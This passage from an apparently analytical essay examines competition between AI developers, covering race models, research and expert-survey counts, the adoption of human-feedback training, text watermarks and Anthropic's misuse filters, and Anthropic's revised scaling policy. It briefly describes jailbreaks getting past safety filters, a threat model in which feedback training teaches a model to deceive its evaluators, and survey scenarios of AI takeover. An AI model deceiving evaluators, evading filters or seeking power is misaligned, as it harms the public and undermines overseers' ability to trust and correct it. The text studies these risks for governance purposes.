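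Arbel and Tokson consider the strongest counterargument, that an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a permanent one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. If they are wrong, the case for racing looks stronger. *Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that international cooperation could bring most of the promised benefits at much lower risk.

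The models can accommodate part of this criticism. If a company loses little by coming second, enmity is low, and the models predict a safer race. Gan also considers a case in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real leaks are slower and less complete, but they reduce the reward for rushing in the same way.

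However, companies may race even without a final prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they earn profits continuously and still race when the danger is low. And if company leaders wrongly think that the winner will take everything, they will cut the same corners as if it were true. Arbel and Tokson accept this, and warn that talk of a race can create one and damage safety. Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that racing is wise than to doubt that companies are racing.

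### When a developer will pay for safety

According to the extended formula, a developer invests more in safety when its lead is large, when safety requires few resources and when losing would do it little harm. If any of these factors changes, the amount of safety changes too, even if the danger stays the same.

The formula seems to underestimate safety in the industry of late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level, so *d* is close to zero, and the formula predicts almost no safety at any positive tax. Yet both companies test their models and pay for safety research. Perhaps these measures put them at little disadvantage in the race, or perhaps customers, laws and fear of disaster make up for the disadvantage. A company deciding whether to use a particular technique would have to take all of these into account.

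The later models add three predictions. A developer that is behind but could still win may cut costly safeguards before the leader does. Companies that can see each other's work are more likely to keep their safeguards if their rivals do, and to all drop them if one company does. A rule that binds every developer should preserve more of these safeguards than a promise by one developer.

If a company keeps an expensive safeguard that no customer or law requires, even after a close rival has visibly dropped it, the simple race models are wrong about that company.

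## Counts of papers and surveys of researchers

Researchers have modelled AI races for more than a decade, but a few models don't show how much attention competition gets across the field. Counts of papers and surveys of researchers cover more of it.

### How often lists of AI risks include competition

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a database of risks copied from documents that classify the risks of AI. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 categories. One category, competitive dynamics, covers companies or states that rush to build and release AI for their own advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Another covers AI systems with misaligned goals.

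Competitive dynamics appear in 21% of the documents and misaligned goals in 49%. The average document covers eight of the 24 categories, so the average category appears in about a third of documents. Only four categories are rarer than competitive dynamics. Documents that mention competition also give it little space. It accounts for about 1% of all the listed risks, or one or two entries per document that mentions it. Misaligned goals account for 7%, or about three entries per document that mentions them.

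Competition has become more common in these lists. It appeared in 12% of the documents in the repository's first version, or about five of 43, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. It now appears in about 15 of 74, so roughly a third of the newly added documents mention it. However, the new documents came from experts' recommendations rather than another systematic search, so they may not be typical of recent work.

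These figures probably understate how much researchers write about competition. Slattery and colleagues looked for broad classifications and excluded documents about a single type of risk, so a paper like *Racing to the Precipice* wouldn't qualify. They also put each risk in only one category. If a document warned that rivalry would lead companies to release models that help people build weapons, the team might have filed the warning under weapons.

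But the category includes races between countries, so the share of documents that discuss rivalry between companies may be lower than 21%. A single line about an AI race also counts the same as a chapter on how to prevent one.

### What safety researchers at the companies publish

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 and put each in the category that fitted it best.

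| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even when the work is hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
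| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of deception and test remedies on them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
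| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

The first two categories contain 50 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues counted only technical methods for developing safe systems. They left out technical work that supports regulation, methods for dealing with dangerous models already in use, and ways to make society more resilient. A paper on how companies could avoid a race would also have been outside their scope, so the lack of a category for competition between companies doesn't show that safety researchers ignored the subject. In their count, the companies' published safety work was mostly about individual models, and none of it was specifically about making interactions between AI systems safe.

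The count is also more than two years old, and Google DeepMind has since taken up both of the empty categories.

Companies don't publish all of their research. Delaney and colleagues point out that some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them could help a rival. Competition could therefore reduce the number of safety papers even if companies did as much safety research as before.

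### Do employers influence what researchers study?

Because some research stays private, Delaney and colleagues also asked which topics the companies had commercial reasons to study. They considered whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does well by these standards because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful.

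They expected the companies to still have little incentive to study model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought progress on these topics might be slow without help from governments, charities or universities. They left the companies' values out of the analysis. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but it was unclear how this would affect their choice of topics, and growing financial stakes could make them more interested in profit.

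If commercial incentives shape research, company researchers should choose different topics from university researchers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Companies contributed to 383 of the safety papers and universities to 795, but safety made up a larger share of the companies' output.

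The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only the universities still published research on bias. Strauss and colleagues estimated that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with the most serious problems of AI in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, harmful errors, and problems in medical and financial applications. They got these figures by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which can miss papers that use different words.

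Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives help explain the gap. Companies know the most about how their products fail, but publishing this could put off customers or attract regulation. The paper also describes research teams working more closely with product teams and companies keeping more of their findings to themselves.

The comparison supports only part of this argument about incentives. The universities had no chatbots to sell, yet they studied deployment almost as rarely as the companies did. Strauss and colleagues suggest another reason for this: outsiders can't see the records of how people use AI products and what goes wrong. The difference in research on bias fits the argument better, because university researchers did study bias, but the companies may have left that subject to others.

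Even so, the companies' choices may influence researchers elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities. If other researchers choose topics the way the companies do, a topic that suits the companies could dominate the field even though most safety researchers don't work for them.

None of this evidence measures how much researchers study competition. Strauss and colleagues counted papers about products in use, not papers about the pressure to release them. Researchers at frontier developers can also study competition, as three OpenAI researchers did in their 2019 paper on cooperation.

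### What experts think of the danger

Researchers may worry about competition without publishing anything on it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported on a survey they had sent to 135 prominent AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020. The 75 who replied were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of these explanations was:

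- A single hostile AI system quickly became powerful enough to take over the world.
- Developers accidentally trained several AI systems to seek influence, and people lost control of them.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people really wanted.
- Developments in AI led to a catastrophic war or made one much worse.
- Someone deliberately misused AI.
- Something else happened.

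The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". But respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios about misaligned AI.

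None of the options named competition between companies as the cause. Critch published the production web story only after the survey, so respondents who had something similar in mind would have had to choose "something else". Competition could also contribute to any of the named scenarios. In a reply to a reader, Clarke expected some kinds of cooperation to make both catastrophic misalignment and war less likely. The survey shows that safety researchers had no single threat model in common in 2020, but it doesn't measure how much they worried about a race.

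Some of the researchers behind the MIT repository asked experts the question directly in a newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

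The experts rated severity only for those of the repository's 24 categories that they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and again assuming that companies and governments would take practical, affordable precautions.

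Competitive dynamics ranked second for severity, with an average of 3.49 out of 5. This was practically level with dangerous AI capabilities in first place and with weapons and cyberattacks in third. Competition is therefore near the top of the list for severity, although it is 20th of the 24 categories for how often documents in the repository mention it. The gap between competition and misaligned goals also looks much smaller in the survey than in the repository:

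| | Competitive dynamics | Misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repository documents that mention it | 21% | 49% |
| Share of surveyed experts who said they knew about it | 25% | 46% |
| Chance of catastrophic harm without new precautions | 17% | 17% |
| Chance of catastrophic harm with practical precautions | 7% | 9% |

The drop from 17% to 7% for competition was among the largest for any risk. The experts may think races are relatively easy to calm. One wrote that there are "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics" and suggested that developers set up a jointly owned insurance company to police one another. But the precautions were only vaguely defined, so the experts may have had different ones in mind.

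The high ranking also calls for caution. Only 68 experts said they knew about competitive dynamics, and people may specialise in a risk because it worries them. When all the experts could choose up to three main concerns from the full list, competition wasn't among the five most popular. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%. The question was about which risks were most worrying as causes of harm, and some experts may have seen a race as a reason for attacks or accidents rather than as a harm in itself. The survey's executive summary also omits competition from the most severe risks it lists.

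For nearly all the risks, the experts gave the most responsibility to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. According to the survey, competition could weaken the two groups with the most responsibility, because it puts developers that take precautions at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

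### Technical researchers and governance researchers

The counts support a narrower criticism of technical researchers than critics usually make. Up to mid-2024, published safety work at three leading companies was mostly about individual models. This is consistent with the claim that researchers leave out competition, but the counts don't show whether competition affected their choice of methods. A researcher might develop a cheap monitor because the company has only months to install it, and Delaney and colleagues would still count the result as a paper on controlling untrusted AI. The expert survey can't answer this either, because only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company.

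The evidence that governance researchers neglect competition is weaker. The repository's rules exclude the specialised papers in which these researchers are most likely to analyse competition, and experts who know the subject consider it one of the most severe risks. But only a minority seem to specialise in it. In the 2025 survey, 57% of the experts said they knew about failures of AI governance in general, more than twice the share who said they knew about competitive dynamics. A governance researcher can easily write about regulators and standards without working out how rival companies will respond to them.

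A better count would classify a random sample of safety papers by whether they omit competition, hold it fixed or model it.

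## Three safety techniques and why companies did or did not adopt them

Mathematical models of the AI race treat safety as a single quantity with a known tradeoff, but companies decide about one technique at a time. OpenAI quickly made training from human feedback part of its products, but it held back a text watermark for years. Anthropic's filters against misuse took a lot of computing power to run until its researchers found a more efficient design.

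### A company's calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety technique cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points. On average it prevents this much harm:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Using the technique would cost an AI company $100 million, so society as a whole would come out $900 million ahead. But most of the victims would be outsiders. The company expects to bear only 1% of the harm itself, through lawsuits and lost sales, so its own gain is much smaller:

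1% × $1 billion = $10 million

A company that cares only about profit will not spend $100 million on a safety technique that is worth $10 million to the company and $1 billion to society. It would reject the technique at any cost above $10 million, although society would benefit at any cost below $1 billion.

Other things can change the decision. Let *G* be the harm that the technique prevents and *b* the share of that harm the company would bear. Let *v* be the extra profit if customers like the technique, *f* the fine for not using it, *T* the alignment tax, and *c* the profit lost when customers leave for rivals that don't use it. The company adopts the technique when

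*bG* + *v* + *f* > *T* + *c*

This condition adds the technique's running cost and its appeal to customers to the earlier condition for keeping a monitor. In the example, *bG* is $10 million, *T* is $100 million and the other terms are zero. The company would adopt the technique if researchers cut the tax below $10 million, if courts made the company pay for more than 10% of the harm, or if customers or a regulator made the technique worth another $90 million to it. Leaders who care about outsiders will act as though *b* were larger.

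The term that depends most directly on competitors is *c*. It falls to zero if every rival uses the technique too.

### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) recalls wanting a basic method for training AI on people's judgements, which researchers could later extend to tasks that people find hard to judge. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive for the method to be practical.

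OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with more ideas for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors:

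1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred its answers about 85% of the time.

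The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where a model should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased. When asked for toxic text, its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's because it followed instructions better.

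Ouyang and colleagues also measured the alignment tax. Training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took about 1.6% as much computing as training GPT-3 had (60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640). The tax also included lost ability, since the new model did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step of training. The model then beat GPT-3 on one of the tests but still lagged on translation and two reading tests.

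Ouyang and colleagues, alignment researchers at a leading developer, wanted a low tax for a commercial reason. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they wrote, and they worried that a tax would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models. They chose and measured their method with adoption in mind, but they treated competition as fixed and didn't analyse how rivals would respond.

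In January 2022, after more than a year of trials, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for developers who built products on its models. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it also trained with human feedback, and by January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

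The company's calculation favors adopting human feedback even if *b* is zero, because the technique costs little and customers like the result, which makes *v* larger than *T*. Competition then helps the technique spread, as Gleave pointed out.

However, the method rewards whatever evaluators like, and they may like the wrong things. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a business customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Evaluators can also reward flattery, a problem OpenAI had to deal with in a 2025 update to GPT-4o. In Cotra's takeover argument, training on human feedback teaches the imaginary model Alex to deceive its evaluators. The success of human feedback therefore doesn't show that companies would adopt a costlier method for finding hidden motives.

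### Did this safety research speed up the race?

Some safety researchers regret the commercial success of human feedback. If a safety technique makes AI more useful, it attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for more powerful models. Researchers then have less time to solve the problems the technique doesn't address.

Christiano defended the work against this argument in 2023. He argued that researchers can study harder alignment problems more productively once somebody has put the basic solutions into practice, and that doing so teaches them how to turn theory into working systems. He also thought human feedback wasn't very important to profits at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He expected that companies would have developed human feedback sooner or later anyway. He guessed that his work on human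 feedback and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter compared the effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was built for conversation and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

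The two came closer to agreeing when they compared the $10 billion with total investment in AI. The commenter estimated that total at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that figure, and estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. The commenter still expected more harm, because the $10 billion would go more directly into building AGI and because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

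They also disagreed about how much human feedback had contributed. The best comparison available was between two OpenAI models from before ChatGPT. One had learned by imitating answers that people rated highly, and the newer one was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

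All these figures are guesses by people with strong views on the question. As the commenter noted, if Christiano is right that companies would have developed the technique anyway, safety researchers can also take less credit for it. Christiano answered that it matters whether something happens sooner and in a different way, which is fair but applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

The argument is most plausible for techniques that customers want. In the company's calculation, a large *v* makes a technique easier to adopt and the race more profitable. A technique that doesn't appeal to customers is unlikely to attract investment, but if only careful companies adopt it, they bear the cost alone, and more reckless companies may overtake them.

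### Text watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's output. At many points in a sentence, several words would fit, and a watermarking system can use a secret rule to slightly favour some of them. A detector with the same rule then checks whether the favoured words appear more often than expected by chance.

Watermarks can help people recognise machine-written propaganda, spam and homework, though they would do nothing to stop an AI takeover. They are useful for studying whether companies adopt safety techniques, and why, because they mostly benefit people other than the user who generates the text, and some users would rather not have their text marked.

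In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a reliable detection tool of this kind but had not released it. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), people at the company had discussed the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about one. Releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button".

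OpenAI carried out two surveys in April 2023, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the results. In one, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users thought such tools would get people wrongly accused of using AI. Just under 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks "and a rival didn't".

OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting. A spokesperson called the method "technically promising" but said it had important risks, including that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT*.

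These concerns may have been sincere. The surveys don't measure how much each reason mattered, and people who say they would use a product less don't always do so. But the users' answers show how a company in a race could lose customers by adopting a safety technique. Willison argued that if one company adds a watermark, determined cheats will switch to another company's model, so the watermark catches few of them and drives customers away. If every company had a watermark, users would have no reason to switch. The two companies faced the same collective action problem with their monitors.

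Google used watermarks anyway. In 2024 it built its own system, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbots, which its researchers believed was the first large-scale use of a watermark for AI-generated text. That October it published the tool for anyone to use. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the researchers compared about 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Pushmeet Kohli, one of the researchers, stressed that the method needed little computing power and that a more sophisticated one would be useless if companies couldn't run it at scale.

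A company could therefore adopt a watermark despite competition, even without a law requiring it. Google may have had less to lose, since it earned most of its money from advertising rather than its chatbot. It may also have judged the risk of false accusations differently. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What changed when the law required watermarks

In 2025, China introduced a national standard for labelling AI-generated content. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), the standard covers text as well as images, sound and video, and specifies where each label must appear.

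By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it. This requirement, in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, apply it to text as well as to images and synthetic voices.

Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission explains that a company that doesn't sign must still comply, and must prove that its own methods are adequate. Its list of signatories (European Commission, 2026) includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai weren't on the list in mid-November.

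The largest companies soon changed what they did:

- **Anthropic** announced that all new Claude models from 2 August would watermark their text. Keverenge (2026), in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, reports that this applies worldwide and that Anthropic will add marking to its older models during a transition period. In Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermarking works*, the company gives compliance with the AI Act as its reason. It says that the watermark has no practical effect on quality, costs nothing extra and can't identify a user.
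- **OpenAI** announced a system called textGrain in October. By default it marks text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only for eligible users in the EU. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, adds that businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere in the world.

If OpenAI had simply changed its mind about watermarks, it would have had little reason to treat a user in Paris differently from one in New York. The difference suggests that *f*, the cost of breaking the law, outweighed the other costs in Europe but not elsewhere. The law also reduced *c* by requiring rivals to add watermarks at about the same time. Better technology may also have contributed, since textGrain may differ from the tool OpenAI held back in 2024, but it wouldn't explain the difference between regions.

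Anthropic's decision shows that a regional law can have worldwide effects. If a watermark costs nothing to run, a company may find it simpler to offer everyone the same version of a model. Anthropic took some commercial risk by starting two months before OpenAI. A TechRadar article took its title from one prediction, *I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers*. Anthropic's revenue was still running at about $81 billion a year in late 2026. We can't tell from this total whether some customers left because of the watermark, but there doesn't seem to have been a mass departure.

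It is less clear whether the watermarks do much good. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that textGrain detects about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) when OpenAI sets it to wrongly flag about 1% of other text. If somebody changes a quarter of the words, it detects only 17%.

Imagine a school that checks 1,000 short essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. The detector would correctly flag about 80 of those and wrongly flag about 9 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. If the cheats changed a quarter of the words, it would catch only 17 of them and still accuse about 9 innocent students. About a third of its accusations would then be false:

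9 ÷ (17 + 9) ≈ 35%

The ChatGPT users who worried about false accusations in 2023 therefore had reason to worry. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to its detector first. Companies adopted watermarks because of the law, but the watermarks are still not hard to remove.

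### Anthropic's filters against misuse

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, but some users get around this training with techniques called jailbreaks. In February 2025 Anthropic announced an additional safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that check what a user asks and what Claude answers, and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, called a constitution. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons.

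Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. An improved version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in tests from 86% to 4.4%. It still had a substantial alignment tax, raising computing costs by 23.7% and making Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. These refusals matter commercially because a student or chemist with a legitimate question can take it to another company.

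Anthropic's researchers then looked for a cheaper design. One attempt examined each answer together with the question that prompted it, and more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks, but increased computing costs by 50%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how they solved this problem with two stages:

1. A very cheap detector, called a probe, checks every exchange. It reads signals that Claude's own network has already computed while writing the answer, so it needs almost no extra computing power.
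2. If the probe finds something suspicious, a more expensive classifier examines the whole exchange and helps decide whether to block it.

The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only passes cases to the next stage and doesn't refuse them. The new system adds about 1% to computing costs. During a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. It also seems to be more secure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours, testers found no single method that could get detailed answers to all eight dangerous test questions.

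To apply the calculation at the start of this section, suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on computing power to run its models. The 2025 filters would cost it $237 million a year, and the 2026 filters about $10 million. If the company gains $10 million from the reduced risk of catastrophe, it would reject the 2025 filters. It would roughly break even on the 2026 filters, so even a small benefit to its reputation would make them worthwhile.

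Anthropic chose to develop the filters even while they were expensive. A company that considered only its immediate profits might have stopped after the prototype. Perhaps Anthropic's leaders cared more about harm to outsiders, expected the cost to fall, or thought that a disaster involving Claude would ruin the company. Its researchers don't separate these motives, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that the first version's extra computing and refusals made it less practical to deploy.

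According to the same paper, OpenAI also uses a similar multi-stage system to catch dangerous biology requests. Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals, yet both run a safeguard that most customers notice only when it wrongly refuses them. The simplest race models predict less safety than this from companies that are almost level, though the low cost of the newer design makes it less surprising.

The benefit of filters to society also depends on other developers, because an attacker blocked by one company can try another company's model. Each additional company that uses filters leaves attackers with fewer alternatives, but a company has little reason to count this wider benefit when it decides how much to spend on them.

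### Price, customers, rivals and law

The three techniques differ in almost every part of the company's calculation:

| | Human feedback | Text watermarks | Filters against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost to run or train** | Under 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 | Very little | 23.7% more computing in 2025, about 1% in 2026 |
| **Benefit to the company** | A much more useful product | Small, and some users object | Lower risk of a disaster or scandal |
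| **Effect of rivals** | Encourage adoption | Discourage adoption unless they use watermarks too | Win customers whose harmless requests the filter refuses |
| **Role of law** | None in its early adoption | Decisive for OpenAI and Anthropic | Not among the reasons Anthropic gives |

All three kinds of threat model predict that companies would adopt human feedback, so it is the least useful case for deciding between them. This case shows that alignment researchers can correctly predict whether companies will adopt a technique without analysing competition in detail, as long as customers want what the researchers want.

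The example of the filters supports threat models that treat competition as fixed, in which a company's decision to adopt a safeguard depends on how much the safeguard burdens it. Anthropic's researchers reduced that burden, and the filters became much easier to deploy. But Anthropic was also willing to pay for an expensive early version, which fits these models less well and suggests that how much burden a company will accept depends partly on who runs it.

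Watermarking is the best evidence that threat models should treat competition as a variable. The main obstacle to OpenAI releasing its watermark in 2023 was how customers would react, which depended on what rivals did. A researcher who looked only at computing costs would have wrongly expected a release that year. OpenAI adopted a watermark after a law applied to its rivals too, and used it by default only where that law was in force. Google's earlier decision shows that companies in the same market can still choose differently.

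Three cases are too few to show how often each pattern occurs. All three techniques also eventually reached products, and researchers outside the companies may never hear of a technique that managers quietly rejected. None of the three required a company to delay a major model by months. Based on race models, a close rival would probably make that kind of sacrifice the hardest.

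## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it couldn't make them safe enough. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published safety policy to set out which safeguards a developer's models need at each level of capability. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, mainly because of competition.

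### The original promise

The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model could do something dangerous, then Anthropic had to have certain safeguards ready. Anthropic (2023) grouped these into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs:

- **Level 1** was for obviously harmless systems, such as a chess program.
- **Level 2** was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving advice on biological weapons that was too unreliable to use. Anthropic put its model at the time, Claude 2, at this level.
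- **Level 3** was for models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic would have to make such a model hard for criminals to steal, and expert testers would have to try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from it.
- **Level 4 and above** had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to define each level before it trained models belonging to the level below.

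A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its computing power, adjusted for better training methods, grew fourfold. It wanted the tests to give a warning when a model still had only about a sixth of the computing power at which it would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests should give a warning from 100 units. A model that passes at 99 units would be tested again at 396, before it reaches 600.

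Anthropic promised that if a test indicated danger and the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training until they were, unless a closer look showed that the test had been too conservative. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

These rules took almost no account of rivals. Anthropic refused to consider other companies' models when it judged its own, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". A catastrophic risk from Claude would not become acceptable just because a rival's model posed the same risk. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its own limits after consulting governments.

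### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the new clause applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but said it would also press the US government to act.

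In May 2025 Anthropic activated the Level 3 safeguards, though it wasn't certain that its models needed them. They included the misuse filters whose first version took so much computing power. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters, which may help explain why it kept working on them despite that demand. This is the company's own assessment, but it describes a promise that worked as intended and placed a manageable burden on the company.

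The next levels looked much harder because they would probably have required protection against hackers working for powerful states. The research institute RAND had concluded in a report that the strongest form of such protection was "currently not possible". Anthropic also found its thresholds difficult to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies didn't clearly show that the risk was high. By the time researchers finished a study, more powerful models were available.

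Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

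The company kept the Level 3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It moved the more demanding measures, such as protecting models from state hackers, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone. It also introduced two kinds of public document:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** lists goals that are ambitious but not binding. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.
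- **A Risk Report**, due every three to six months, estimates how dangerous Anthropic's models are and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk.

### When every company adds nothing to the risk

The new policy lets Anthropic consider marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to that from everyone else's models. Apart from the emergency exception, the 2023 policy was based on a model's total risk.

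Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies have models that could help someone build a new kind of weapon. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, and has a 10% chance of success with it. If all three companies add safeguards, the chance falls to 1%. If only one does, the chance stays at 10%, because the attacker can use another company's model. Each company can then truthfully say that leaving its own model unguarded adds nothing to the risk, although together the three unguarded models raise it by nine percentage points.

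A company would pause because of the 10% under the 2023 rule, but all three companies could continue under a marginal rule.

Anthropic has set some limits on this reasoning. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge when overall risk is high, even if Anthropic's own contribution is small. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its rivals' and describe the company's efforts to obtain regulation. The report must be approved by the board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help keep the company to its public mission. These steps make the decision more visible and harder to make casually, but three companies could still reach the same conclusion.

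### Three promises about competitors

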